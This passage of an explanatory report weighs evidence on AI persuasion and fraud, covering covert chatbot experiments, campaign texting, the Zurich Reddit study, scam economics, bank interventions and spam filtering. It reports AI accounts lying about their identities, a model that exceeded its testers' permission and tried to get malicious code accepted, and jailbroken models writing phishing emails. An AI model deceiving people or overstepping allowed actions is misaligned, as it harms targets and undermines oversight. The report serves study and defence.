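|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

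A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The one-percentage-point estimate has a margin of error from about −2 to +4, so the covert campaign may have won no supporters.

### Where the effect went

The covert arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the overt conversation, and the difference can be roughly explained from the data.

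Many participants never heard the argument they were assigned. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group heard no mention of basic income in the full eight weeks, and the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. Adjusting for those who never heard the argument doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations.

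The effect also seems to have faded quickly. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them the adjusted effect was 0.14, about double again. That is still only two-fifths of the overt effect, perhaps because the chatbot said so little about basic income in covert conversations. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in overt conversations. The comparison by timing is only suggestive, because people who happened to discuss money on the last day may differ from those who didn't.

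Mentioning the argument more often might not have made it more persuasive. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The AI itself was capable enough, since the same two models moved views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation in a separate paid test. Secrecy does not entirely remove the effect either. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to praise it, views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The main difference is that in these tests the researchers chose the subject and paid people to talk about it.

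The comparison favors the overt conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas a participant in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. In the contest with champion debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the overt effect here faded to the same extent, it would be about 0.05 standard deviations, not far above the covert one. Part of the tenfold gap may therefore come from measuring the overt effect sooner.

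### The price of staying hidden

A covert persuader must say enough to change someone's mind but not so much that they notice. Even with this restrained chatbot, people in the covert group were a little more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, though the weekly $4 gave them a reason to stay.

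*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on shopping, found a larger drop in persuasion when a chatbot hid its intentions. A chatbot that was free to promote sponsored products got about 61% of participants to choose one. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning participants in advance made no clear difference, but telling the chatbot to hide its intentions cut the figure to 41%.

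A determined company could do more to persuade users than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. They also studied a single issue for two months, with participants who knew that they might encounter persuasive material. A chatbot that could draw on years of a user's conversations might find better opportunities to persuade them, and a superintelligence might be more persuasive in 54 words.

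The researchers paid for more conversations than many people would otherwise have, on a topic chosen because it offered openings for persuasion. Elections come up less often. The team cites an Anthropic analysis of one week in late September 2026, just before the midterms, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

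People's limited interest in the persuader's subject is an obstacle even when every message gets past spam filters. Still, a small effect could add up on a popular chatbot. If the estimate of one percentage point were right and held for 10 million voters, it would add 100,000 supporters.

### How many people answer

In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns could try AI conversation on voters who hadn't asked for it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Ace Parsi, who told the reporter he was personally "pretty against AI", used one in his run for Congress as a Democrat in West Virginia.

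The best-documented case came earlier in the year, in an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, offering a "virtual assistant" to answer questions about the candidate the group supported. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that another firm had sent 2.5 million AI texts by July, which led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both rates are lower than the 1.7% response rate that Tadepalli takes from CBS.

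To recruit participants, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, offering to pay them to use a free assistant, and 4,423 enrolled. They left out nearly everyone with a Yahoo address because they doubted the emails would get through, so spam filters had some effect even on a university study.

| Approach | People contacted | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email invitation to a paid study lasting months | 4.97 million | 4,423 enrolled | 0.09% |
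| Ad on Meta offering $1 to chat | 8,253 | 73 typed at least two statements | 0.9% |
| AI texts in Wisconsin | 1.1 million | over 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| AI texts from one firm | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The responses are not equivalent, since enrolling in a study takes far more effort than answering a text, and some of the people who replied to a campaign may have been asking it to stop. But three different attempts to start a political conversation each got a response from about one person in a hundred. The Meta ad, from the cost study by Chen and colleagues, has become a standard illustration of the problem. A news feature in *Science* in August 2026 also used it, according to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026).

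A small minority does engage at length. Tadepalli reports that, of the 1.7% who responded in the midterm campaign, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times as long as a typical experiment. That would be 1,700 to 3,400 people for every million texted.

The commenter of 2021 imagined phone calls, and AI can persuade people this way too. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, an experiment published in *PNAS*, 4,300 people spoke by phone to lifelike AI voices that argued against their views. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), reports that the calls lasted two or three minutes, concerned defence spending or aid to the poor, and on average moved people towards the AI's side. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. But the participants had agreed to take part and knew they would be dealing with an AI. The experiment shows that a short call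 can persuade people once they are on the line, but not how many strangers would answer.

### What election results can reveal

Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If AI messages changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

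This is weak evidence about persuasive conversation. The laboratory studies tested conversation, but the money went mostly on advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections even when AI generates them. No one knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could hide a one-point effect in either direction.

Texting campaigns were too small to show up in the results. The overt conversation about basic income shifted support by 21 percentage points. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had had a conversation that effective, the campaign would have gained about 2,100 supporters, or 0.2% of the people it texted, which is too few for any poll to detect. One would therefore expect no visible swing whether AI wasn't persuasive at all or was very persuasive but hardly anyone talked to it.

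Campaigns could run a fair test by randomly choosing which voters receive the texts, then comparing how recipients and non-recipients vote or answer a later survey. This would be cheap because campaigns already have the lists.

Tadepalli also argues that experiments attract people with weakly held beliefs, who treat the AI as a trusted source. The field experiment suggests this is not the full explanation, because people in the overt conversation changed their views much more than those in the covert group, though both groups came from the same pool. However, all of them were volunteers from nearly five million people invited, so the 99.9% who did not volunteer might be harder to persuade as well as harder to reach.

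### Influence operations, and the ones nobody found

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than political campaigns, and they have had access to the same AI. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT to run false accounts. The first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (an operation that provokes a government response or a call to violence). Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

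Those operations used models from 2024 or earlier, and the scale measures how far they spread, not how many minds they changed. More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the watchdog group the Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, and nobody appears to have measured whether they did. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists recent cases of AI being used for extremist recruitment and multilingual propaganda, but warns that such examples don't show how effective the influence was.

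A more basic objection is that the record contains only the operations that somebody caught, so it would not include an operator who won over a large audience without arousing suspicion. This matters less for the operations OpenAI reported, because OpenAI can spot operators by what they ask ChatGPT to write, whether or not anyone reads the result. If good writing were enough to attract an audience, some of the operators OpenAI caught should have had one. The objection is stronger for groups that run their own models, because AI companies learn nothing about them.

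### The experiment on Reddit

The best evidence that covert AI persuasion can work on people who haven't agreed to an experiment comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a commenter changes the poster's mind or seriously challenges their view, the poster awards them a "delta."

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates. A human reviewed the comments before they went up, according to Willison (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover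 they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the researchers reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human commenters.

Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, puts the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) finds the AI's readiness to lie more striking than its ranking. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Most laboratory studies rule out such lies, but a real manipulator would have no reason to avoid them, so the experiment was more realistic in this respect than the ethical studies.

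Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Shadowbanning hides an account's posts from other people without telling its owner. But the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them as planned (Ho, 2025), a step that an operator with worse intentions would have skipped.

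The moderators told the forum's users in April 2025, and they reacted furiously. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and considered legal action. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, but they dropped the study after the backlash and never formally published it. Its comparison with human commenters has therefore not been through a journal's peer review. The comparison may also favour the AI, because the human average includes hasty remarks.

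The experiment weakens the case that AI persuades only in laboratories. The targets were real people, unpaid and unaware, and some of them changed their minds, or at least said so in public. It is weaker evidence against the argument about attention, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them. The number of such people limits how far the method could scale. The operation was also tiny, with four deltas per account over four months, and a larger one would have given the spam filters more activity to detect.

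### Whether attention is a limit or a skill

The sceptics mostly treat attention as an obstacle that persuasive ability can't remove. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups take for granted. By that standard, Linch places the AI of September 2026 between the median person and the median professional, even though it has beaten debaters and canvassers. Linch and Tadepalli agree on most of the facts, but the definition affects what to expect from a superintelligence, because if getting attention is a skill, an AI that is better than people at every social task will be better at that too.

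Holding people's attention is at least partly a skill. Some politicians and entertainers hold the attention of tens of millions of people, while most of their rivals can't. The texts in Wisconsin offered a virtual assistant and a chance to ask about a judge's record, which is not a very enticing opening. An AI that tailored its texts to each voter's worries, or posed as an old friend, would probably get more than 1% to reply. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best humans at social influence even though it is well within the human range today.

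However skilled they are, persuaders also compete for the same limited hours of people's attention. If one campaign found an opening line that got 10% of strangers to reply, others would copy it, and people would learn to ignore it. A single AI might become as widely followed as the most popular human, but a million accounts run by the same AI could not each have an audience of that size.

So the evidence supports the sceptics on mass political persuasion by the AI systems built so far. It supports them less when an AI needs to persuade only a few people, or people whose jobs require them to read messages from strangers. AISI describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which an AI model, trying to solve a cybersecurity test, went beyond what its testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Maintainers read proposed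 changes from strangers as part of their job, so the model didn't need to persuade the 99% of people who ignore such messages.

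## Why fraud needs far fewer successes than political persuasion

A fraudster can get rich from a hundred victims, far fewer people than a political campaign usually has to persuade to change an election result. The hypothetical campaign in the first section sent 10 million messages and got 100,000 people to engage. If only one in a thousand of those people lost $20,699, the average across all cybercrime complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the operator would take about $2.1 million from 100 people.

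Votes also have to come from the right district by a fixed date, whereas a fraudster can take money from victims anywhere. An attacker who wants access to a computer system may need to deceive only one person, if that person has the right password.

On the other hand, fraud involves a step that political persuasion lacks. A convinced voter only has to vote, but a convinced victim usually has to get a payment past a bank or payment company:

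takings = people deceived × share of payments that clear × average payment

AI can plainly help with the first factor. The second depends largely on institutions that never read the AI's messages.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

In 2008, computer scientists measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent it. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites, including an online pharmacy. The fake pharmacy took no payments, so the researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

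Over 26 days, computers in the Storm botnet tried to send 347.6 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their orders would have brought in $2,732. The researchers estimated that they observed about 1.5% of the network, and that the whole pharmacy campaign earned around $7,000 a day.

A campaign can make money from one success in 12 million emails only if sending costs almost nothing. A spammer who had rented the network would have lost money. Delivery cost a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so the mailing would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what it earned. The researchers' best explanation was that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid only for programmers.

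A fraud operation can spend much more on sending messages if each success earns more. The pharmacy emails earned about $8 per million sent. If the same share of recipients had each lost $20,699, the FBI's average loss, a million emails would have earned nearly $1,700. A real scam of that size would probably convince fewer people, since they would have to pay much more than the pills cost.

Storm also sent emails that tried to get people to run a program disguised as a digital postcard. The researchers' harmless version ran on 541 computers after 122 million emails, or one computer for every 226,000 emails. That is about 55 times the pharmacy's success rate, perhaps because opening a card seems free. This rate is more relevant to an attacker who wants access rather than money. Both rates are old, and the researchers warned against applying them to other campaigns.

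### Why scammers write implausible messages

After Storm sent an email, nobody had to persuade the buyer any further, because the buyer ordered from a website. Many frauds take more work. Someone who answers a letter about a fortune stuck in Nigeria will have questions, and the scammer may spend days answering them before the person pays or gives up.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that implausible letters help scammers find victims. Most people delete a message that mentions Nigeria. The few who reply are unusually gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who will never pay. Herley derived this from a mathematical model, and some scammers may simply be bad writers.

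In the model, a fraction *d* of people would pay if a scammer worked on them. Each of them yields a net gain *G*, and each person who doesn't pay costs *C* in wasted effort. Working on everyone earns an average of *d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C* per person, which is positive when

*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, targeting everyone is profitable only if each success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, and it is hard to tell in advance who will pay.

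In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer ranks a real prospect above a hopeless one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are real prospects, the most profitable plan is to pursue about a quarter of the population, which catches 82% of the prospects. If only 1% are, the most profitable plan is to pursue about 1.6%, which catches about 34% of them. So when prospects become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24.

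Cheap AI conversation has the opposite effect. Suppose each victim yields $1,000.

| Cost of talking to someone who never pays | Failures the scammer can afford per victim |
|---|---|
| $10 (five hours of work at $2 an hour) | 100 |
| $1 | 1,000 |
| 5 cents | 20,000 |

The AI's side of a short political chat cost five cents in the trial on Meta. A scam that lasts for weeks would cost more, but probably still much less than a person's time.

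With conversation this cheap, scammers have less reason to drive sceptics away. A plausible opening would bring more replies, including from careful people who take weeks to convince, so the absurd stories that help people recognise a scam may become rarer. Small thefts also become worthwhile. If one person in 100 pays, a scammer who spends $10 on each failure has to take about $990 from each victim to break even, while one who spends five cents has to take only about $5.

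Failed attempts still set a scammer back a little, though. An AI that argues with a thousand sceptics gives each of them a chance to report it, and the scammer has to replace any account that a provider closes. Herley also points out that even thieves who steal millions of passwords have to recruit people to move the money out of the victims' accounts.

### Tests of AI-written scams

Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, so most experiments on AI fraud measure an earlier step. They often study phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get someone to open a link or reveal a password.

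Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' groups in California who had agreed to join a study about emails. Each volunteer received one to three messages. Twelve different people clicked, each on one of the 268 emails. That is 4.5% of the emails and 11% of the people, although with so few participants the true share of people could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

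Those 12 people opened a link and lost nothing. Some real victims would stop at the next page, when it asked for a password or card number. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. The study included no emails by human scammers, so we can't tell from it whether AI is better at this than people are.

One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers about a real scam that had recently almost succeeded. The bank stopped it by declining the transaction.

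People seem far more willing to say they would click a link than to click it. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 evaluations of AI-written messages, about eight times the rate of actual clicks among the Californian volunteers. The messages and participants were different, but the gap is a good reason not to use stated intentions to predict actual clicks.

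*Engineered Persuasion* also tested four levels of personalisation. The most personalised messages were 7.6 points more convincing than the least, on a scale from 0 to 100. That gain is modest, but larger than in the British political experiments, where personal details added less than half a point. Personal details may matter more in phishing because they make the sender seem to be someone the reader already deals with. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which studied AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts, found that readers were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal or came from a more credible sender.

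AI may have a larger advantage in scams that depend on long relationships. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared AI with human operators in text conversations over seven days. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study was small, and complying with a researcher's request is very different from handing over savings. But it is one of the few tests of AI persuasion over more than a few minutes.

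Criminals already do this at scale without needing much AI. According to the FBI, most cryptocurrency investment scams come from organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025. AI could let these groups run more conversations with fewer workers, or let someone without forced workers enter the business.

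### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI received 22,364 "AI related" complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

A complaint gets this label if it mentions AI. It doesn't have to show that the criminal used AI or that the scam would have failed without it. The total could therefore include a victim who put money into a fake AI trading system, even if people wrote every message, and might leave out one who spent a month talking to a chatbot they believed was a person.

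So the true figure could be higher or lower. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved, and points out that only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams had a reported link to AI. This suspicion is reasonable, but the gap could also exist because most investment scammers didn't use AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, mainly because so much of the money went to investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $119,000 for all of them.

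Reported losses from impersonation are smaller than the publicity about cloned voices might suggest. Victims reported losing about $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier or lawyer to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion, of which complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million. These figures are incomplete, because the FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime covers only 13,496 complaints, about 60% of the total.

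The FBI's figures are better evidence of how few victims a fraudster needs. At the average loss for investment fraud, an AI could steal $1 million by defrauding nine people.

### Stopping the payment

Even after a scammer has convinced someone, a bank can still prevent the loss by holding an unusual transfer while it checks it. The delay also gives the customer time to phone a relative or have second thoughts. A hold helps most when a scam relies on panic, and less when the victim has spent two months getting to know the scammer. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. A hold of a day or two would not have made most of them suspicious.

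A recipient check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a fake lawyer whose account belongs to someone else, unless the scammer has given the victim a reason to expect a different name.

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to refund most people whom scammers trick into sending a bank transfer. The scammer still keeps the money, but the sending and receiving banks split the cost of the refund, so the receiving bank now has a financial reason to look for customers who collect stolen funds.

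When these checks fail, an FBI team can ask banks to freeze stolen money before the thief moves it on. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58% of the money. But someone had to notice and report the fraud in time, and the amount frozen equals only about 3% of the year's reported losses.

Stealing a password requires less from the victim than getting them to send money, and the losses can be just as large. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $360 million. Passkeys are a defence that doesn't depend on the customer's judgement. A passkey is a secret that stays on a person's phone or computer and works only with the website that registered it. People can read a password or a texted code to a caller, or type it into a fake site, but a fake site can't get a usable login from a passkey even if it fools the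 victim completely, because the device checks the site's address.

Being more persuasive would not help an AI get past a passkey directly, but it might persuade a company's help desk to reset the login, or persuade customers to log in and make the transfer themselves. Both are possible today. Phishing-resistant login therefore protects better against theft of access than against investment fraud, where victims send the money willingly.

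### Whether payments are still a choke point

In 2011 there was good evidence that payments were the weakest part of the spam business. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced three months of spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, from the email to the delivery of the goods. The researchers made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. A few banks handled payments for 95% of the products, and one bank in Azerbaijan processed more than 60% of the purchases. According to Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*, the researchers considered payment handling one of the main weak links.

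Spammers can replace a blocked website quickly and cheaply, but finding another bank willing to process their card payments takes longer. Pressuring three banks could therefore hurt spammers more than blocking thousands of websites, however good their emails are.

That choke point existed because the spammers were running shops, and shoppers expect to pay by card. A scammer who has won a victim's trust can choose the payment method. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. The share was 84% for investment fraud but under 3% for business email compromise, because a company that thinks it is paying a supplier expects to pay by bank transfer.

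No bank can recall a cryptocurrency payment once the network has confirmed it. But most victims have to buy the cryptocurrency first, often with money from a bank account, and the thief has to sell it to get ordinary money. Banks, exchanges and the operators of cryptocurrency cash machines can intervene at those points. Some evidently don't do so often enough, since victims reported losing $389 million through cryptocurrency cash machines in 2025, about two-thirds of it from people aged 60 or over.

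Victims of these scams often pay several times, so a warning after the first payment can still save part of their money. The FBI estimates that its calls to the 3,780 victims saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. In one case, the FBI stopped a victim from selling a house to invest another $500,000.

Card payments are therefore a much weaker choke point than they were for the spam shops of 2011. It is hard to tell how much weaker from loss figures, because they measure what victims sent, not what thieves managed to spend.

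Thieves who use bank transfers need accounts that don't lead back to them, so they recruit money mules to receive the money and pass it on. Some mules know what they are doing, but others are victims themselves. The FBI's definitions of romance and employment fraud both include people whom a scammer tricks into laundering money.

In one FBI case, an elderly home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million in March 2025 to an account named in an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale. The FBI got the bank to freeze the money. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, criminals tricked a city government in Oregon into wiring more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer.

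The thieves lost the $6 million because they used the same account twice. More mules would have protected them, and the FBI describes account takeovers in which 50 or more transfers go to different accounts at several banks at once. Recruiting mules also takes persuasion, so an AI that is good at fraud would probably be good at this too. But the more it steals, the more mules it needs. A theft of $1 million might pass through a handful of accounts, while stealing billions through banks would take thousands of mules, any of whom could go to the police.

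## How abusive messages and false accounts are detected

Banks step in after a scammer has convinced someone. Email providers try to stop the message before anyone reads it, and many of their checks don't depend on how well it is written.

### One email, from sending to inbox

When an operator sends an unsolicited email to a Gmail user, the sending computer must first connect to Gmail, which reveals the computer's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require that address to belong to a named server whose public record points back to it, and they require the connection to be encrypted.

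Gmail also checks sender reputation, a score that a provider gives an account, domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) or number based on its past behaviour. Senders who share an IP address share its reputation, so one spammer can get everyone else's mail marked as spam. Google advises new senders, who have no good record yet, to start with small numbers of willing recipients and build up slowly, because a sudden jump in volume can lower their reputation or trigger limits.

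Three authentication checks test whether an email comes from the domain it names. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving provider can check against the domain. With DMARC, the owner tells providers what to do with messages that fail these checks, or that pass them for a domain other than the one in the "From" line.

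*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Levine and Herr, 2026) sets out the current version of DMARC, which leaves the final decision on how to handle a message to the receiving provider. Such standards change slowly; work on this version began in earnest around 2019, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026).

Gmail requires every sender to authenticate mail with SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as a domain that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does this once is permanently classified as a bulk sender. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules. The rules don't cover mail sent to the accounts Google provides to businesses.

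Email authentication makes it hard for a stranger to send mail in a bank's name. It doesn't show that the sender is honest, because a fraudster can authenticate mail from a domain they own.

Gmail also checks links in messages for dangerous websites and warns users before they download a risky attachment, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. It can delay a suspicious message to inspect it further. When Google first described this practice, it was delaying fewer than one message in 2,000, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*.

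A text classifier estimates from the wording how likely a message is to be malicious. If the message reaches the inbox, the recipient can report it as spam, which lowers the sender's reputation and makes the sender's next message less likely to reach the inbox. Google tells senders to keep complaints below one per 1,000 messages and never to reach three. Delivery gets worse as the complaint rate rises. Bulk senders with more than three complaints per 1,000 messages can't get Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that rate for seven consecutive days.

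Google's upper limit of three complaints per 1,000 emails is hard for unsolicited mail to stay under. About one person in 100 answered the campaign texts and chat adverts of 2025 and 2026. If an email campaign got the same response, and only a third as many people reported it as answered it, it would reach the limit. A superintelligence might write messages that annoy fewer people, but it would still have to keep almost everyone from reporting them, including the 99% who have no interest in the subject.

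### How a classifier weighs the words

A simple text classifier uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a message is malicious after the software has found some clue in it. The rule is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after the clue = odds before × (how often the clue appears in malicious messages ÷ how often it appears in good ones)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% of messages are malicious, so the odds that a message is malicious start at 1 to 99. The phrase "verify your account" appears in 20% of malicious messages and 0.1% of good ones, so it is 200 times as common in malicious messages. A message with that phrase therefore has odds of 200 to 99, or a 67% chance of being malicious, up from 1%. If a provider blocked every such message, about a third of the messages it blocked would be good.

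Suppose the message also links to a website registered the day before, and that such links are 300 times as common in malicious messages as in legitimate ones. The odds that it is malicious rise to about 606 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. A provider that blocks anything above 95% would block this message.

An AI could write the same message without the telltale phrase. Because 80% of malicious messages and 99.9% of good ones lack the phrase, its absence lowers the odds that the message is malicious only slightly, multiplying them by about 0.8. With the suspicious link, the odds are about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%. The filter would deliver the message unless it had another clue, such as a bad sender reputation.

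This calculation treats the clues as independent, but in real mail they tend to appear together. Newer classifiers learn combinations of clues from millions of examples instead of multiplying a separate score for each phrase. They still have to account for how rare malicious messages are.

### Why a provider can't simply block more

Suppose a filter handles a million messages, of which 10,000 (1%) are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. A wrongly blocked message is called a false positive.

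| Filter | Malicious messages stopped | Malicious messages missed | Good messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 9,900 | 100 | 990 |
| Better writing cuts the catch rate to 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Provider tightens the filter: catches 99% again, wrongly blocks 1% | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |

Better writing lowers the catch rate from 99% to 90%, so the share of malicious messages delivered rises from 1% to 10%. In the formula for a mass campaign, that means the campaign reaches ten times as many people. A small drop in a very high catch rate can therefore remove most of a filter's value.

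In the last row, the provider blocks messages at a lower estimated probability of being malicious. This stops 900 more malicious messages but also blocks 8,910 more good ones, about ten for each extra malicious message. Some of the good messages would be job offers, invoices and hospital appointments, and a provider that blocked that many would soon lose customers.

The right threshold depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. If *B* is the harm from blocking a good message and *M* the harm from delivering a malicious one, the provider should block a message when

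probability that it is malicious > *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*)

If blocking a legitimate message does 19 times as much harm as delivering junk, the provider should block a message only when it is at least 95% likely to be junk. For a scam that could empty someone's savings account, the harm from delivering it, *M*, is much larger, so the provider should block on weaker evidence. The provider can also reduce the harm from mistakes by sending a message to the spam folder, delaying it or adding a warning instead of blocking it. Google acknowledges that Gmail marks some legitimate messages as spam, which recipients can correct.

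The same filter's usefulness also depends on how common malicious messages are. At the time of the ITPro article, Google said spam made up 50% to 70% of the mail Gmail received. If half of the million messages were malicious, the filter in the first row would block 495,000 of them along with 500 good messages. If only ten were malicious, it would block about 1,000 good messages to stop those ten. Filters are therefore well suited to stopping mass campaigns, but much less suited to stopping messages that an AI has written for a few carefully chosen people.

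Language models can also filter messages, but they face the same trade-off. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing and half legitimate. One strong result caught 93.7% of the phishing emails but blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. At those rates, filtering the million messages above would block about 37,600 good messages, or about four for every malicious one blocked. Only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions remained attractive once Litvak penalised false positives.

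How many phishing emails a model caught depended heavily on its instructions. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, missed under 1% of them when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. Models whose instructions made them rely on a single clue caught up to 50% fewer when the attacker controlled that clue. Litvak concludes that a model probably also needs outside information, such as a domain's age.

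These tests don't predict how Gmail would perform. Litvak made the task harder by deliberately choosing phishing links that were hard to recognise, but the unusually uniform legitimate emails made it easier. The models were also given only the message, while a provider has a record of the sender's past behaviour.

Most of these checks target junk and fraud. A truthful, polite email in favour of a tax cut is persuasion in the broad sense, but a classifier would find nothing malicious in it. The provider can still act on complaints, sending volume and the sender's reputation.

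### What providers say they catch

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's page on Gmail's safety. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) gives the same percentage for phishing and malware. If 10 million blocked emails a minute were exactly 99.9% of all unwanted emails, about 10,000 a minute, or 14 million a day, would get through.

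A provider can calculate such a percentage only from the abusive messages it eventually recognises. The total omits any scam so convincing that neither Gmail nor the victim identifies it. This matters more for persuasive AI than for ordinary junk, because the best-written messages are the most likely to go uncounted.

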